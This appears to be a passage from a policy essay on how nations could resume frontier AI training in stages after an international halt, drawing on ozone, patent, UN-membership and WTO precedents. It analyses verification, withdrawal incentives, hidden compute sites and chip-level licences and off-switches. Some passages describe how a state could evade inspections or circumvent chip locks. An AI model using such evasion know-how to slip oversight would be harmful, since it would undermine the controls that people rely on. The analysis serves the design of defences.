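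Almost all Group 1 countries met the 2024 freeze, but this is weak evidence of effort because the limit is above past use. HFC use in developing countries as a whole fell after 2022, before any rule required it, which is more impressive. It is too early to judge Group 2, whose limits start in 2028. Three of its ten members, Iran, Iraq and Qatar, had not ratified the amendment by November 2026.

### Patents and the extensions that kept coming

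The Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS), in force since 1 January 1995, requires members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) to protect patents, copyrights and trademarks. Its transition rules, reproduced in the Japan Patent Office's *TRIPS Agreement 7*, gave every member one year to comply. Developing countries had until 2000, or until 2005 for patents on types of product that their patent laws had not previously covered, such as medicines. Countries that the United Nations lists as least developed had until 2006, and the WTO's TRIPS council had to extend that deadline if they made a reasoned request.

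Some duties applied to countries in transition from the first day. Countries that didn't grant patents on medicines still had to accept applications and keep them in a "mailbox" for later examination, as Geuze describes in *Implementation of TRIPS*. Developing countries also couldn't make their laws less consistent with the agreement during the transition.

India introduced WTO patent rules in 2005, when its time ran out. The LDCs asked for more time, and got it, three times:

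- In 2005 the United States offered five years, then six, and accepted a delay until July 2013, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *LDCs agree to shorter extension for TRIPS implementation* (2005).
- In 2013 the council extended the delay to July 2021, as Managing IP's *Poorest countries granted TRIPs extension* reports.
- In 2020 the LDCs asked to be exempt for as long as they stayed on the UN list and for 12 years afterwards, according to Third World Network. The council gave them until July 2034, or until they leave the list if that comes first.

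A delay of 11 years may therefore last 39½ years. The agreement's wording probably contributed to this, since it promised extensions to the LDCs but not to India. The LDCs were also much poorer, and few companies lost much by waiting for patents there.

The date for leaving the list is also negotiable. Bangladesh was due to leave in 2024, but the UN moved the date to 2026 because of the pandemic. According to The Daily Star's *LDC graduation*, a UN committee has since found that the country exceeds the thresholds on all three criteria by a significant margin, but it still recommended more time. In late October 2026, less than four weeks before the new date, the General Assembly postponed the exit to November 2029. No country objected, according to Prothom Alo's *Bangladesh’s LDC graduation postponed by 3 years to November 2029*.

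Bangladesh had good reasons to ask. A locally made version of one lung cancer drug costs at most 16,500 taka a month there, while the original costs over 700,000 taka in Canada, according to *How to keep cancer drugs affordable after LDC graduation*, an opinion piece in The Daily Star. But the WTO had tied the end of the delay to a status that a different body controls, and that body's member states had little reason to refuse the request.

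### Why AI reverses the effect

All three treaties help late countries by letting them continue the restricted activity after others have stopped. China, for example, could make CFCs for years after American factories had to close. Ending a halt on AI training in stages instead helps the leading countries, because those that are ready first can resume training while others still can't.

Extra time to comply does not by itself help a country that may not train until it qualifies. Giving it ten more years to qualify only means that it may have to wait that long to train. An AI rule that followed the Montreal Protocol's approach would stop the leading countries and let the others continue training, as a catch-up ceiling does during a halt.

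Commercial interests are also reversed for AI. According to DeSombre, American chemical companies wanted international limits on CFCs, partly because foreign competitors would face the same costs and foreign customers would need substitutes. AI companies that restart first, by contrast, earn more if foreign competitors remain halted. Exempting a small country from CFC limits does little harm because damage to the ozone layer grows with every tonne, whereas a single badly run training project could cause a disaster whatever the size of the country.

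A grace period for AI would therefore need to do something other than postpone a duty. It could require the leading country to wait, set lower conditions for late starters, or include funding for them to meet the full conditions.

### A wait between qualifying and training

Suppose country A qualifies and then has to wait *w* months before its first run above the ceiling. Its rival B qualifies *g* months after A and may start as soon as A's wait is over. A's head start is then

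max(0, g − w).

If B needs 14 months longer than A to prepare, a 12-month wait reduces A's head start to two months. With the four-month doubling time used earlier, A's systems would handle tasks 1.4 times as long as B's when B restarts, instead of 11 times. Preparing faster would still let A start sooner, but A would gain a smaller advantage over B.

If the wait lasted until B qualified, B could block A by never qualifying. If B could ask for extensions, as least developed countries can under TRIPS, it could always find a reason. The treaty should therefore fix the length of the wait and allow no extensions. A single clock should start when the first country qualifies, so that a third country can't restart it by announcing that it is nearly ready. Countries that qualified before the clock ran out would start together.

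Ending the wait early once B qualifies seems like an improvement, since the wait would then have no purpose. The drawback is that B could be ready in month 8 and delay applying until month 12 to gain time to build data centres. B would also lose four months of training, so it would do this only if it was short of chips. A would lose at most the rest of the 12 months.

Country A could also abuse the wait by installing chips and testing methods in small permitted runs. At the rates assumed earlier for the overhang, its first run after a year would use 7.5 times as much effective compute as a run on the day it qualified. The parties could limit that run to the amount of computation A requested when it applied, which would leave only the gain from better methods, about threefold.

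### Lighter conditions under a low ceiling

A late starter could instead begin before it met all the conditions, but only with smaller runs. Under the two ceilings from the earlier example, late starters could train up to 10^25 FLOP with fewer inspectors and simpler safety cases, while fully qualified countries could train up to 10^26.

The ceiling would have to be set per training run, not per person as in the Montreal Protocol. An allowance of 10^15 FLOP per person would let India, with about 1.4 billion people, do a run of 1.4×10^24 FLOP, which is above the main limit in the MIRI draft. New Zealand, with about five million people, could reach only 5×10^21 FLOP, which the draft doesn't require anyone to report.

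Developers from strict countries would probably train in lenient ones to save money. If a run of 10^25 FLOP costs $15 million and the full conditions add $5 million, a company that rents chips in a lenient country saves a quarter of the total. That is far less than the price difference that attracted CFC smugglers, but a model is much easier to move than gas cylinders. The company could also do the first 10^25 FLOP of a larger run there and finish at home. To prevent this, regulators would have to add up all the computation used on a model, wherever it took place, and examine the early stages under the full conditions before allowing more training.

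A rule that reserved the lighter conditions for local companies and users would be hard to enforce, as the CFC rule on domestic needs was. Licences and records for every run should start on the first day, before smuggling becomes a business. The parties could also copy the TRIPS rule against weakening existing laws, so that a government couldn't attract developers by removing checks it already had.

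The lenient country may then prefer never to qualify fully, because it would lose this business if it did. A final date for the grace period would prevent that if the treaty set the date and no outside body could change it. The date would also have to be soon, since about two years of progress in training methods would make up for the lower ceiling.

Lighter conditions face a more basic objection. If runs of 10^25 FLOP are safe with fewer checks, the leaders can ask for the same treatment, and if they aren't safe, nobody should carry them out. The parties could answer that a few such runs are acceptable but many are not, and reserve them for countries that are behind. They would then need to cap the number of runs as well as their size.

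### Money to meet the full conditions

Paying for inspectors, testers and secure buildings is the safest of the three forms because it doesn't lower any standard. It would cost far more than governments now pay to protect the ozone layer through the Multilateral Fund, which has $695 million for three years, or about $232 million a year. If the full conditions cost each country $2 billion a year, as in the earlier example, ten countries would need $20 billion a year, roughly 86 times as much. Sharing data centres and inspectors would reduce the cost.

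Countries that lead in AI would have a reason to pay late into a fund for AI, because underpaying would keep their rivals waiting. Rich countries that underpay the Multilateral Fund, by contrast, risk more damage to an atmosphere they share. Leading countries could also delay projects without withholding money. DeSombre recounts that the Multilateral Fund's executive committee, which has 14 member states, rejected all the agencies' work programmes at its third meeting because they were confusing and overlapped. The committee had good grounds, but a rival on such a committee could raise similar objections to delay projects by months.

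The countries that resume training first should pay into the fund for late starters before their first run, and the treaty could make this payment a condition of qualifying to train. An independent manager would then release the money as projects reached agreed milestones. A country that received money every year until it qualified would have less reason to finish, so most of each grant should depend on completed work that inspectors can check, such as a secured data centre or a trained inspection team.

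The Montreal Protocol's rule protecting countries that receive inadequate help would be dangerous for AI training, because an unsafe training run is just as unsafe when the country lacks money. A late starter that hadn't received its grant could instead ask the treaty body to stop the leaders' ceiling from rising until the leaders paid. That would tempt it to claim that no sum was enough, so the test should be whether the agreed payment arrived, which a bank statement can show.

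## Who decides the order, and by what rule

Any staggered resumption needs somebody to decide which country resumes training next. This involves three decisions, which different bodies can make. The first is the rule for ranking countries, for instance by safety. The second is the finding that a particular country meets the conditions. The third is the release, the legal act that lifts the limit for that country.

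If a country that passes inspection still needs a vote before it can resume training, another government can keep it waiting without disputing the inspectors' finding. In the ivory trade, inspectors found China's controls effective in 2005, but the committee that could release the ivory refused to approve China until 2008. Under the Iran deal, the inspectors' finding brought sanctions relief the same day. Finke's proposed organisation would draft conditions for relaxing the limits, but it wouldn't rank countries.

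### Five rules for four countries

Suppose four countries, A, B, C and D, have qualified, and the parties release one every six months. A and B are rivals, and so are C and D.

| Country | Yearly risk of causing a disaster | Distance behind the frontier | Inspectors it supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | None | 60 |
| B | 3% | 7 months | 100 |
| C | 0.5% | 24 months | 10 |
| D | 1.5% | 36 months | 40 |

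Each rule produces a different order.

| Rule | Order | Head start between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Safest first | C, A, D, B | 12 months for A |
| Furthest behind first | D, C, B, A | 6 months for B |
| Largest contribution to verification first | B, A, D, C | 6 months for B |
| By lot | Any of 24 orders | 10 months on average, for either |
| In cohorts that hold rivals together | A and B, then C and D | None |

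Any government that knows these figures can work out which rule suits it. C would choose safest first, D furthest behind first, and B the verification rule. A can restart first only if it wins the draw or shares a cohort with B. The parties would therefore find it easier to agree on a rule before they know their scores, though they already know roughly who is ahead.

Ranking countries by safety requires more precise measurements than checking whether each one meets a minimum standard. A country that pays for 600 trials without a failure can show that its failure rate is below about 0.5%. An equally safe country that pays for 300 can show only that its rate is below 1%, so the richer country would go first. Countries could also hide accidents to improve their scores, or lower a rival's rank by stealing one of its models, which would prove the rival's security inadequate.

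Letting the country furthest behind resume first fits Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, in which a laggard adds no danger until it reaches the old frontier. But this rule rewards a country for hiding its best model. And if the next country can start only once the laggard has caught up, the laggard could delay it by taking its time. Fixed start dates would prevent that delay.

The verification rule rewards something every party needs, but in this example it lets the most dangerous country resume first. A rival can also lower a country's count. If A refuses visas to 50 of B's 100 inspectors, B's total falls to 50 and A, with 60, resumes first. The parties could instead count the inspectors a country offers, whether or not its rivals admit them, but B could then raise its total by offering people it knows A will refuse.

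A public draw is hard to manipulate, and no rival can delay it by disputing evidence, but countries can still improve their odds through alliances. If C would let A's companies train in its data centres, A in effect holds two of the four tickets and has an even chance of training first. A draw can also produce a very uneven result. There is a one-in-six chance that A and B are first and last in the order, 18 months apart. At the four-month doubling time used earlier, the first country's systems could by then handle tasks about 23 times as long as the other's.

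Grouping rivals into cohorts that resume training on the same date avoids a gap between them. But unless the wait has a fixed limit, each rival can delay the other by failing to qualify. Rivalries also overlap. India is a rival of both Pakistan and China, and China is also a rival of the United States. A cohort of all four countries would contain most of the world's AI chips, so the schedule would be close to a common date.

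### Who could apply the rule

| Who decides | Source of information | Likely bias | In a deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| A technical agency | Its own inspectors | Too much caution, or deference to powerful members | The country stays halted until the agency's head or board decides |
| A council of member states | Agency reports and members' intelligence services | Towards allies | A majority decides, or nobody resumes if the council needs consensus |
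| The UN Security Council | Agency reports and members' intelligence services | Towards the five permanent members | A veto keeps the country halted |
| The United States and China jointly | Their own inspectors and intelligence services | Towards preserving their shared lead | Nobody resumes, or one of the two leaves |
| States that recognise each other's findings | Each state's own regulator | Towards allies and against rivals | Some states accept the restart and others call it a breach |

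A technical agency would have the best access to the evidence, but it could be too cautious or too lenient. It should lean towards caution because everyone will blame it if it approves a country that then causes a disaster, while few people will notice if a safe country waits a year too long. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* warns that people who approve safety cases may instead underestimate risks because they want to succeed. It argues that incentives work well where inspectors can count something, such as chips, but don't govern how a person interprets ambiguous evidence. Judging a safety case for an untrained model takes far more interpretation than checking a seal on a centrifuge.

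A council could overrule a biased agency, though its size affects how often it can act. Suppose each member has a 90% chance of approving a country that is ready, and members judge independently. Two members will both approve it 81% of the time, all five members of a larger council 59% of the time, and all fifteen members of a still larger one only 21% of the time. Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say in changing their draft agreement, so that it can adapt quickly. They also have the United States and China verify compliance independently, so neither has to trust the other's evidence. Independent evidence helps catch cheating, but it also gives the two governments more to disagree about.

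The Security Council already exists and can bind every UN member. But the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have vetoes there, so either could keep the other's training halted indefinitely. Letting a country resume unless the Council votes to stop it would be worse, because either power could then resume training by vetoing the resolution against it.

The United States and China could instead decide the order between themselves. They have most of the chips and the strongest intelligence services, and no schedule would last long without their support. Other countries would have to accept the result. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) warns that dependence on AI controlled by American or Chinese companies would expose other countries' economies and political systems to decisions made elsewhere. A joint decision on when those countries could build their own systems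 would deepen that dependence. Each decision would also require both governments to agree, with nobody to break a tie.

Mutual recognition needs no central body. Each state's regulator examines its own developers, and other states decide whether to accept the result. Four countries would have to make 12 such decisions, and ten would have to make 90. Aviation regulators worked this way after the 737 MAX crashes, but they could close their airspace to the aircraft. A state that rejected another's finding on AI would have no such option, and would have to tolerate the training run or treat it as a breach.

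According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should begin a slowdown by regulating its own companies and then invite China to match it. That avoids a joint decision about who stops first. It would work less well for restarting, because China could match an American restart at once, whether or not its laboratories were ready.

### The missing procedure in Plan A

Plan A describes in detail how governments would monitor computation and threaten each other's data centres, but not how they would settle a dispute. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critic of the AI Futures Project points to an episode in the scenario's 2031. A Chinese company makes progress on continual learning, which would let a model gain new abilities while in use, so tests before release would no longer show what it could do. Chinese regulators see no problem, but American regulators want a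 ban. The two presidents argue and threaten each other until Xi agrees to a ban that also binds the United States. In general, the plan bans training practices "generally agreed to be unsafe by a majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)".

The critic replies that agreements exist to limit this kind of bargaining, as the World Trade Organization's (WTO's) procedure for settling disputes is supposed to do. Governments won't want to expose their economies to a rival's attack without knowing what steps would come before it. The critic also doubts that leaving out such a procedure was an oversight. Any procedure that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing, and neither would want to give other countries the deciding vote.

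One of Plan A's authors replied under the post that the team had debated how much structure to impose and thought it had chosen well, but would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one. Even without one, the author argued, open research and the threat against data centres would improve on the present situation. The critic replied that the lack of structure would itself stop governments from signing. Radar can detect a missile launch, but judging whether an AI project had become dangerous would depend on experts who often disagree.

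A loose agreement can be better than none, but Plan A can manage with less procedure than a staggered resumption because it raises the ceiling for the United States and China together. A staggered schedule would reopen the argument each time a country's turn came. Unlike a common date, a ranking of countries also gives negotiators no natural Schelling point, meaning an option people converge on because it stands out. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* makes the same objection to the plan's caps on robots and computing power.

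### How sixteen states joined the United Nations

Diplomats have faced this problem with rival applicants to international organisations. The UN Charter opens membership to peace-loving states that accept its obligations and are able and willing to carry them out. The Security Council must recommend an applicant before the General Assembly can admit it, so any permanent member can block an application. For years the Soviet Union vetoed applicants supported by Western governments, which in turn opposed Soviet allies.

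In one round, ten of the Council's eleven members voted to admit Libya, Japan, Vietnam, Cambodia and Laos, but the Soviet delegate cast his country's 51st through 55th vetoes, according to TIME's *United Nations Five More Nyets*. He again offered to stop vetoing applicants such as Italy and Austria if the Council also accepted five communist states, but the Council refused.

The International Court of Justice advised in *Conditions of Admission of a State to Membership in the United Nations* (1948), by nine votes to six, that such trades were unlawful. A member could not accept that an applicant was qualified and still make its vote depend on the admission of other states. But the court also recognised that nobody could control the reasons behind a vote. A government could therefore go on bargaining as long as it gave a different reason in public.

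By August 1955, American officials feared being blamed for the deadlock over UN admissions. Wainhouse (1955) warned in a secret State Department memorandum, *U.S. Position on Admission of New Members to UN*, that if Washington blocked a general settlement, Italians might blame it for their continued exclusion and drift towards neutrality. The memorandum proposed that the United States stop opposing the admission of four Soviet allies in Europe if a majority supported it. It advised against a prior agreement with Moscow, which people would regard as a package deal, and suggested informing the Soviet delegation shortly before the announcement.

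On 8 December the General Assembly voted 52 to 2, with 5 abstentions, to ask the Council to consider 18 applicants together. The list left out Korea and Vietnam, which were divided. The United Nations yearbook for 1955 records that the Soviet Union then proposed to settle one applicant at a time. The Council would recommend a state and the Assembly would admit it before the Council voted on the next. If one side broke the bargain, the other would lose at most one admission before finding out. Brazil and New Zealand preferred a separate vote on each state followed by a vote on the whole list, and the Soviet delegate gave way.

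That procedure failed on 13 December. China, still represented by the Nationalist government in Taiwan, vetoed Mongolia, and the Soviet Union vetoed 13 of the other applicants. That left only Albania, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania, and the Council rejected a list of those four.

The next day the Soviet Union withdrew its vetoes and proposed the same list without Mongolia and Japan. The United States tried to put Japan back on the list and won ten votes, but the Soviet Union again used its veto. The Council then approved the remaining 16 countries by eight votes to none, with three abstentions, and the Assembly admitted them all that evening.

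Japan had to wait a year before the UN Security Council unanimously recommended its admission, and the Council rejected Mongolia again, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Recommends Japan's Admission to the UN*. Mongolia had first applied in 1946 and joined only in October 1961, on the same day as Mauritania. TIME's *United Nations Package Deal* reports that the Soviet Union had offered to let Mauritania in if the West and Nationalist China accepted Mongolia. A group of former French territories in Africa wanted Mauritania admitted and threatened to support communist China's claim to a seat if a veto of Mongolia blocked the deal.

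### China and Taiwan one day apart

The same method also worked for China and Taiwan, which disagreed about whether Taiwan was a country. Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China and at first objected to its joining the world trade system at all. After more than two years of negotiation, Beijing cooperated in an arrangement that let Taiwan apply as a separate customs territory called Chinese Taipei (Los Angeles Times, September 1992).

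The chairman of the council of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor, announced the order later that month. Working parties would examine both applications, but the council would adopt China's terms of entry before it examined the report on Taiwan, according to SUNS's *GATT Council Establishes Working Party on Accession of "Chinese Taipeh"* (1992). SUNS (1992) reported in October that members agreed to move ahead with China's application in return for Taiwan's being allowed to go forward.

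Negotiators completed Taiwan's WTO terms before China's, 18 months before September 2001, but the 1992 understanding delayed the final decision, according to the Associated Press' *Taiwan follows China on WTO membership* (2001). WTO members cleared China's terms on 17 September 2001 and Taiwan's the next day. Trade ministers meeting in Qatar approved China's membership on 10 November and Taiwan's on 11 November.

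The short interval protected Taiwan. Members approved its entry by raising no objection, according to Dawn's *Taiwan's membership approved by WTO* (2001). China could not object as a member because its own membership began only on 11 December, according to the WTO's *Protocol on Accession of the People's Republic of China* (2001). If ministers had postponed the decision on Taiwan to their next meeting, China would have had a vote. An AI agreement should likewise give a country that resumes first no new say over its rival's release until the parties have approved that release.

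### What bundling costs

In both cases, governments bundled rival applicants because deciding on them separately would have required trust. The side that admitted the other's candidate first would have lost its leverage to get its own admitted. Bundling meant holding the votes on the same day or consecutive days instead of relying on a promise about a later vote.

Bundling two candidates delays the one that is ready first. In 1955 ten of the eleven UN Security Council members supported admitting Japan, which still waited another year, and Taiwan waited 18 months for China before joining the World Trade Organization. If countries A and B qualify for AI training 18 months apart and the parties bundle them, neither gains on the other during the wait, but both lose ground to any secret project or country outside the agreement. If the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every four months, such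 a rival's systems could handle tasks about 23 times as long by the end of the wait as at the start. A and B also go without whatever benefits the ready country's new systems would have brought.

Bundling also creates pressure to pass a candidate that isn't ready. In 1955 the American delegate said the Soviet allies didn't qualify but abstained to let them in. Australia supported the package but said it rested on political necessity, not principle. The UN could tolerate a few members whose qualifications were doubtful, but an AI agreement may not be able to. If the pass mark in the example above were a yearly risk of 2%, A would pass at 1% and B would fail at 3%. Releasing both anyway would bring the combined risk to about 4%, four times the risk of releasing A alone.

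In 1955, negotiators saved a package deal on UN membership by dropping one disputed applicant from each side and admitting the other sixteen. This would not work for a package of two countries, because dropping the one that isn't ready would let its rival resume training alone.

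## Combined schedules and how to stop again when one country fails

Negotiators can combine a common date, a multinational project and individual qualification, and each combination limits head starts in a different way. Under any of them, some countries will be training while others wait, so the parties also need a way to stop training again if something goes wrong.

### Three combinations

One option is a common ceiling that only qualified countries may use:

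1. The parties set a single ceiling slightly above the old frontier.
2. Each country may train up to it as soon as it qualifies.
3. When safety research justifies another step, the parties raise the ceiling for all qualified countries together.

A ceiling on capabilities limits how far an early starter can pull ahead. If the ceiling is six months of progress above the old frontier, a country that starts two years before its rival can gain a lead of at most six months of progress. The limit weakens if the parties keep raising the ceiling while the rival waits.

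Alternatively, a multinational project could make the first run at each new level:

1. The project trains a model at the new level.
2. Outside testers examine the model for a fixed period.
3. If it passes, qualified countries may train up to that level, and the project prepares the next one.

All the first runs then take place where every member can inspect them. But a country's own model could fail after the project's model has passed, because the country's developers will use different data and methods. So each national run would still need its own safety case.

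The third combination is paired release:

1. Assessors examine two rivals separately.
2. The parties release both on the same date, once both have passed.
3. Other countries start when they qualify, but not before the pair.

As with cohorts, the treaty would need to set a maximum wait.

### Four countries over two years

Suppose country A leads and qualifies at month 0. B is seven months behind, the gap Finke assumes between China and the United States, and qualifies at month 12. C is two years behind, has few chips and qualifies at month 24. D is also two years behind, but it never signed the agreement and has enough chips to advance at the old pace. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China halted, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

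The parties raise the ceiling once a year by six months' worth of progress, starting when the first country or the project resumes. The project needs six months to train and test each level. Countries allowed to train advance at the old pace until they reach the ceiling, while waiting countries make no progress. D is free to train throughout. The table gives A's leads in months of progress.

| Schedule | Month | Who may train under the agreement | A's lead over B | A's lead over D | Most reason to leave |
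|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common ceiling | 0 | A | 7 | 24 | B |
| | 6 | A | 13 | 24 | B |
| | 12 | A, B | 13 | 18 | C |
| | 24 | A, B, C | 7 | 12 | A |
| Project first | 0 | Project only | 7 | 24 | A |
| | 6 | A | 7 | 18 | B |
| | 12 | Project, A, B | 13 | 18 | C |
| | 24 | Project, A, B, C | 7 | 12 | A |
| Paired release | 0 | Nobody | 7 | 24 | A |
| | 6 | Nobody | 7 | 18 | A |
| | 12 | A, B | 7 | 12 | C |
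| | 24 | A, B, C | 1 | 6 | A |

The last column is a judgement about which country loses most by staying. Under the common ceiling, A's lead over B grows from 7 months to 13 while B waits. If B withdrew with the four months' notice that Finke suggests, it could be training by month 4 instead of month 12. Under paired release, A could use the withdrawal clause to start eight months early. Withdrawal is the quicker way back to training whenever a country's wait is longer than the notice period. Finke would leave out the clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, so D's existence also gives A and B a lawful way out.

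At month 12, C is the only member still waiting, and D, which started level with C, is now a year ahead. Unless somebody sold or rented it chips, C would gain little from leaving or from permission to train at month 24. It would do best under the project-first schedule if members received access to the project's models.

By month 24 the main pressure on A comes from D, which gains twelve months of progress a year while the ceiling allows A only six. D would catch up with A at month 48 under the common ceiling. Paired release keeps A and B close together, but D would catch up a year earlier, at month 36. The parties would have to bring D into the agreement or cut off its chip supply before D catches up.

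### When leaving pays

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, model this choice for two rivals in an agreement. Keeping to the agreement is worth 1 to each country, and winning a race is worth *W*. If the agreement breaks down, the race ends in catastrophe with probability *p*. Otherwise, the country that broke it first wins with probability *c*. Losing the race and catastrophe are both worth 0. Breaking the agreement doesn't pay as long as

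W(1 − p)c < 1.

If *W* is 1.5 and *p* is 10%, a country gains by leaving only if it thinks its chance of winning is above 74%. Aarne and Petrie think inspectors could detect a breach quickly enough to make such high odds unlikely. This threshold depends heavily on how much governments want to win, and falls to 56% if *W* is 2.

Their model assumes that the agreement preserves the existing balance of power, but a staggered restart changes it. Suppose A's head start raises its chance of winning to 80%. Leaving is then worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to A, slightly more than staying. B may be ready to leave even earlier. If B expects its late start to reduce the value of staying to 0.6, and would have an even chance in a race that began now, leaving is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.675, which is also more than staying. An agreement that holds during the halt could therefore fail during the restart.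 B is most likely to leave before A pulls ahead, while A is most likely to leave afterwards.

### Stopping one country or all of them

Verification plans contain little about what should follow a breach. *How to Catch a GPU*, for example, covers detection but not how to respond. The best response after a partial restart probably depends on what went wrong.

If a country that has resumed training breaks the rules, stopping everyone would preserve its illegal gain. Under the common ceiling, A should be 12 months past the old frontier at month 18, and B should be one month behind that frontier. Suppose inspectors find that A never paused at the ceiling and is 18 months past the frontier. A general stop would leave A with a 19-month lead. If only A stops, B can reach the ceiling in 13 months and reduce the lead to six months. Removing the rest would require letting B pass the ceiling too, which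 would add to the danger that A created.

If only the offender has to stop, rivals gain from accusing each other. The parties could reduce this temptation by suspending both the accused country's runs and the accuser's while inspectors investigate. If the investigation took ten days, a country that made a false accusation would lose ten days of training. A country still waiting to resume would have no runs to suspend, so the parties could postpone its restart by ten days if its accusation proved false.

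If a permitted run causes harm, the case for stopping every country at first is stronger, because others may be using the same flawed method. Each country could then restart after showing that the cause didn't apply to its own systems. Aviation regulators took a similar approach to the 737 MAX, which was grounded almost everywhere before each regulator cleared it separately. A general stop also avoids penalising the country that reports an accident, as does the collective restart in coordinated pausing.

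If a waiting country trains in secret, a general stop could help it. Inspectors who find one hidden site may have missed another. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that, where a government actively hides its facilities, sites equivalent to 10,000 to 100,000 H100s can't be ruled out. At full speed, 10,000 H100s would finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about four months, so an undiscovered project could complete one during a six-month stop while its rivals' training was paused. A better response would be to close the site, cancel the country's progress towards qualification and search for more chips, while the qualified countries continued training under the existing ceiling. If the secret project had already passed that ceiling, however, the qualified countries would be under pressure to exceed it too.

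### What a stop can undo

The parties can withdraw a country's access to chips. Inspectors can cut the power to a registered data centre and check that it stays off. They can also stop further training, but the developer keeps the model as it was when the run ended and can resume from there if it regains access.

A developer can reverse a deployment as long as it runs the model on its own servers. It can then watch how customers use the model, change the safeguards, block an account or shut the service down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that a developer loses all these powers over any copy whose weights somebody has downloaded. Whoever has the copy can remove the safeguards, retrain the model for another purpose and pass it on without the developer's knowledge. The paper therefore recommends against releasing the weights of the most capable models.

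No one can withdraw a published method. If the parties lowered the ceiling to compensate, as they might after a leak, they would penalise every country for one country's publication, including those that never used the method.

This suggests starting with the permissions that are easiest to revoke. After each rise in the ceiling, a country could first train and test a model in monitored data centres, then sell access from its own servers, and only much later let copies leave those servers. If testers found a fault in the first few months, the parties could still stop the use of every copy they knew about.

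### Chips that need several states' permission

A government that opposed a stop could turn inspectors away, so several proposals would build the stop into the chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains the simplest version, in which a licence acts as a temporary password that unlocks a set amount of work, and the chip slows down or shuts off when that work is done. Al Ramiah and colleagues call this a "pause button", because a treaty body could halt training on chips already in use by refusing to renew their licences.

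The length of the licence determines how quickly a stop takes effect. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) suggests making licences valid for several days, for example, to leave time to repair a broken connection before it disables chips. In seven days at full speed, 100,000 H100s could do about 6×10^25 FLOP, more than half of a 10^26 run. A licence for a fixed amount of computation would set a firmer limit than one for a fixed time.

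Aarne and Petrie describe a more elaborate design. A second processor, sealed in the same tamper-resistant case as the AI chip, would allow only computations that comply with a set of rules. All the approving states would have to digitally sign any change to the rules, which would expire after, say, three months. If the states couldn't agree on new rules, a smaller group, such as a majority, could extend the existing ones. If the two sides didn't trust each other's engineers, each could supply its own processor, and the chip would lock unless both processors gave the same result.

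The number of signatures needed to extend the rules determines which countries can shut down another's chips. If A and B are the only approvers, a majority requires both, so either can shut down the other's chips by withholding its signature until the rules expire. With three approvers, two could work together to extract concessions from the third. If a single signature were enough, A could keep extending the old rules for its own chips after everyone else had installed stricter ones. Aarne and Petrie suggest having chips report which rules they are running. A government could still claim that some chips had gone missing, but the others could then refuse to license those chips.

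They also consider a ratchet, under which rules can only become more permissive. This would reassure countries that nobody could tighten the rules on them later, but it would also make a second stop impossible. For a staggered restart, the parties could build the old limit into the chips permanently and raise it through permissions that expire. If the parties failed to agree to renew them, the old limit would return without a vote, much as UN sanctions on Iran did. Aarne and Petrie describe a similar fallback set of rules but expect it to be very hard to build in early versions.

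Locks on chips could also hurt the countries that obey them. If A found a way around the locks, B's chips would stay locked while A trained. Aarne and Petrie therefore think that an agreement that relied only on verification would probably be more stable, because B could respond as soon as inspectors caught A. But if such an agreement collapsed, every country could immediately use all its chips in a race.

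None of this exists yet at the scale required. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no prototype of a system that requires several parties to approve a training run, and rates the idea as speculative. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), however, gives medium feasibility and an estimate of two to five years for a related system, in which a verifier approves each job before a chip can run it. It warns that the verifier may need to see much of the developer's code.

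### Weights under joint custody

Joint custody of a model's weights would prevent any one country from running or copying the model without the others' consent. Forethought's *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (MacAskill, 2026) proposes splitting the encrypted weights among the founding countries, though it describes the plan as closer to work in progress. The difficulty is protecting the weights while the model is running.

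One possible answer is a secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device that holds the weights and controls their use. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that such modules could support international commitments about who may use a model, but they are still a research goal and wouldn't be a complete solution. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) proposes dividing a model among many participants, each of whom computes only one part. The parts keep changing without altering the whole model's output, so parts collected at different times don't fit together. A participant might still learn enough to build an equivalent model.

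Shared control has worked in a small trial. The UK's AI Safety Institute wanted to test an Anthropic model with a secret set of biology questions, but neither side wanted to show the other its material. They put the model and the questions in a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that its owner can't look into, and each side could approve or refuse every computation. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that the evaluation then ran in under two hours. Frontier training is much harder to protect this way, because it uses thousands of chips at once. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, secure enclaves on AI chips didn't yet work across several chips as of April 2026.

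Even a perfect system would protect only models that were in joint custody from the start. It couldn't recover an earlier copy or stop a country from training a new model elsewhere.

### Collective off-switches

A collective off-switch lets a group of states shut down chips in any member's territory. In the most mature version, a person can cut the power. *How to Catch a GPU* expects this method to remain reliable when other checks fail, provided that all the chips are in known facilities. However, a host government could keep foreign inspectors away from the switch, and the paper does not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

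The alternative is to put switches in the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design in which each chip contains thousands of small circuits that stop working unless they regularly receive a valid licence. Anyone who stole the keys for issuing licences could keep any chip running, and destroying every copy of the keys could disable the chips for good. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* therefore recommends keeping backups of the keys in several places and requiring several independent parties to act together to use them.

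The parties would have to decide how many states must agree to trigger a shutdown. Suppose nine states share this power and each has a 1% chance a year of using it wrongly. If any one of them can act alone, the chance of a wrongful shutdown is about 9% a year. If three must act together, and they make mistakes independently, it falls below one in 10,000. Requiring five would make mistakes rarer still, but an offender would then need only four allies to block a shutdown, instead of six.

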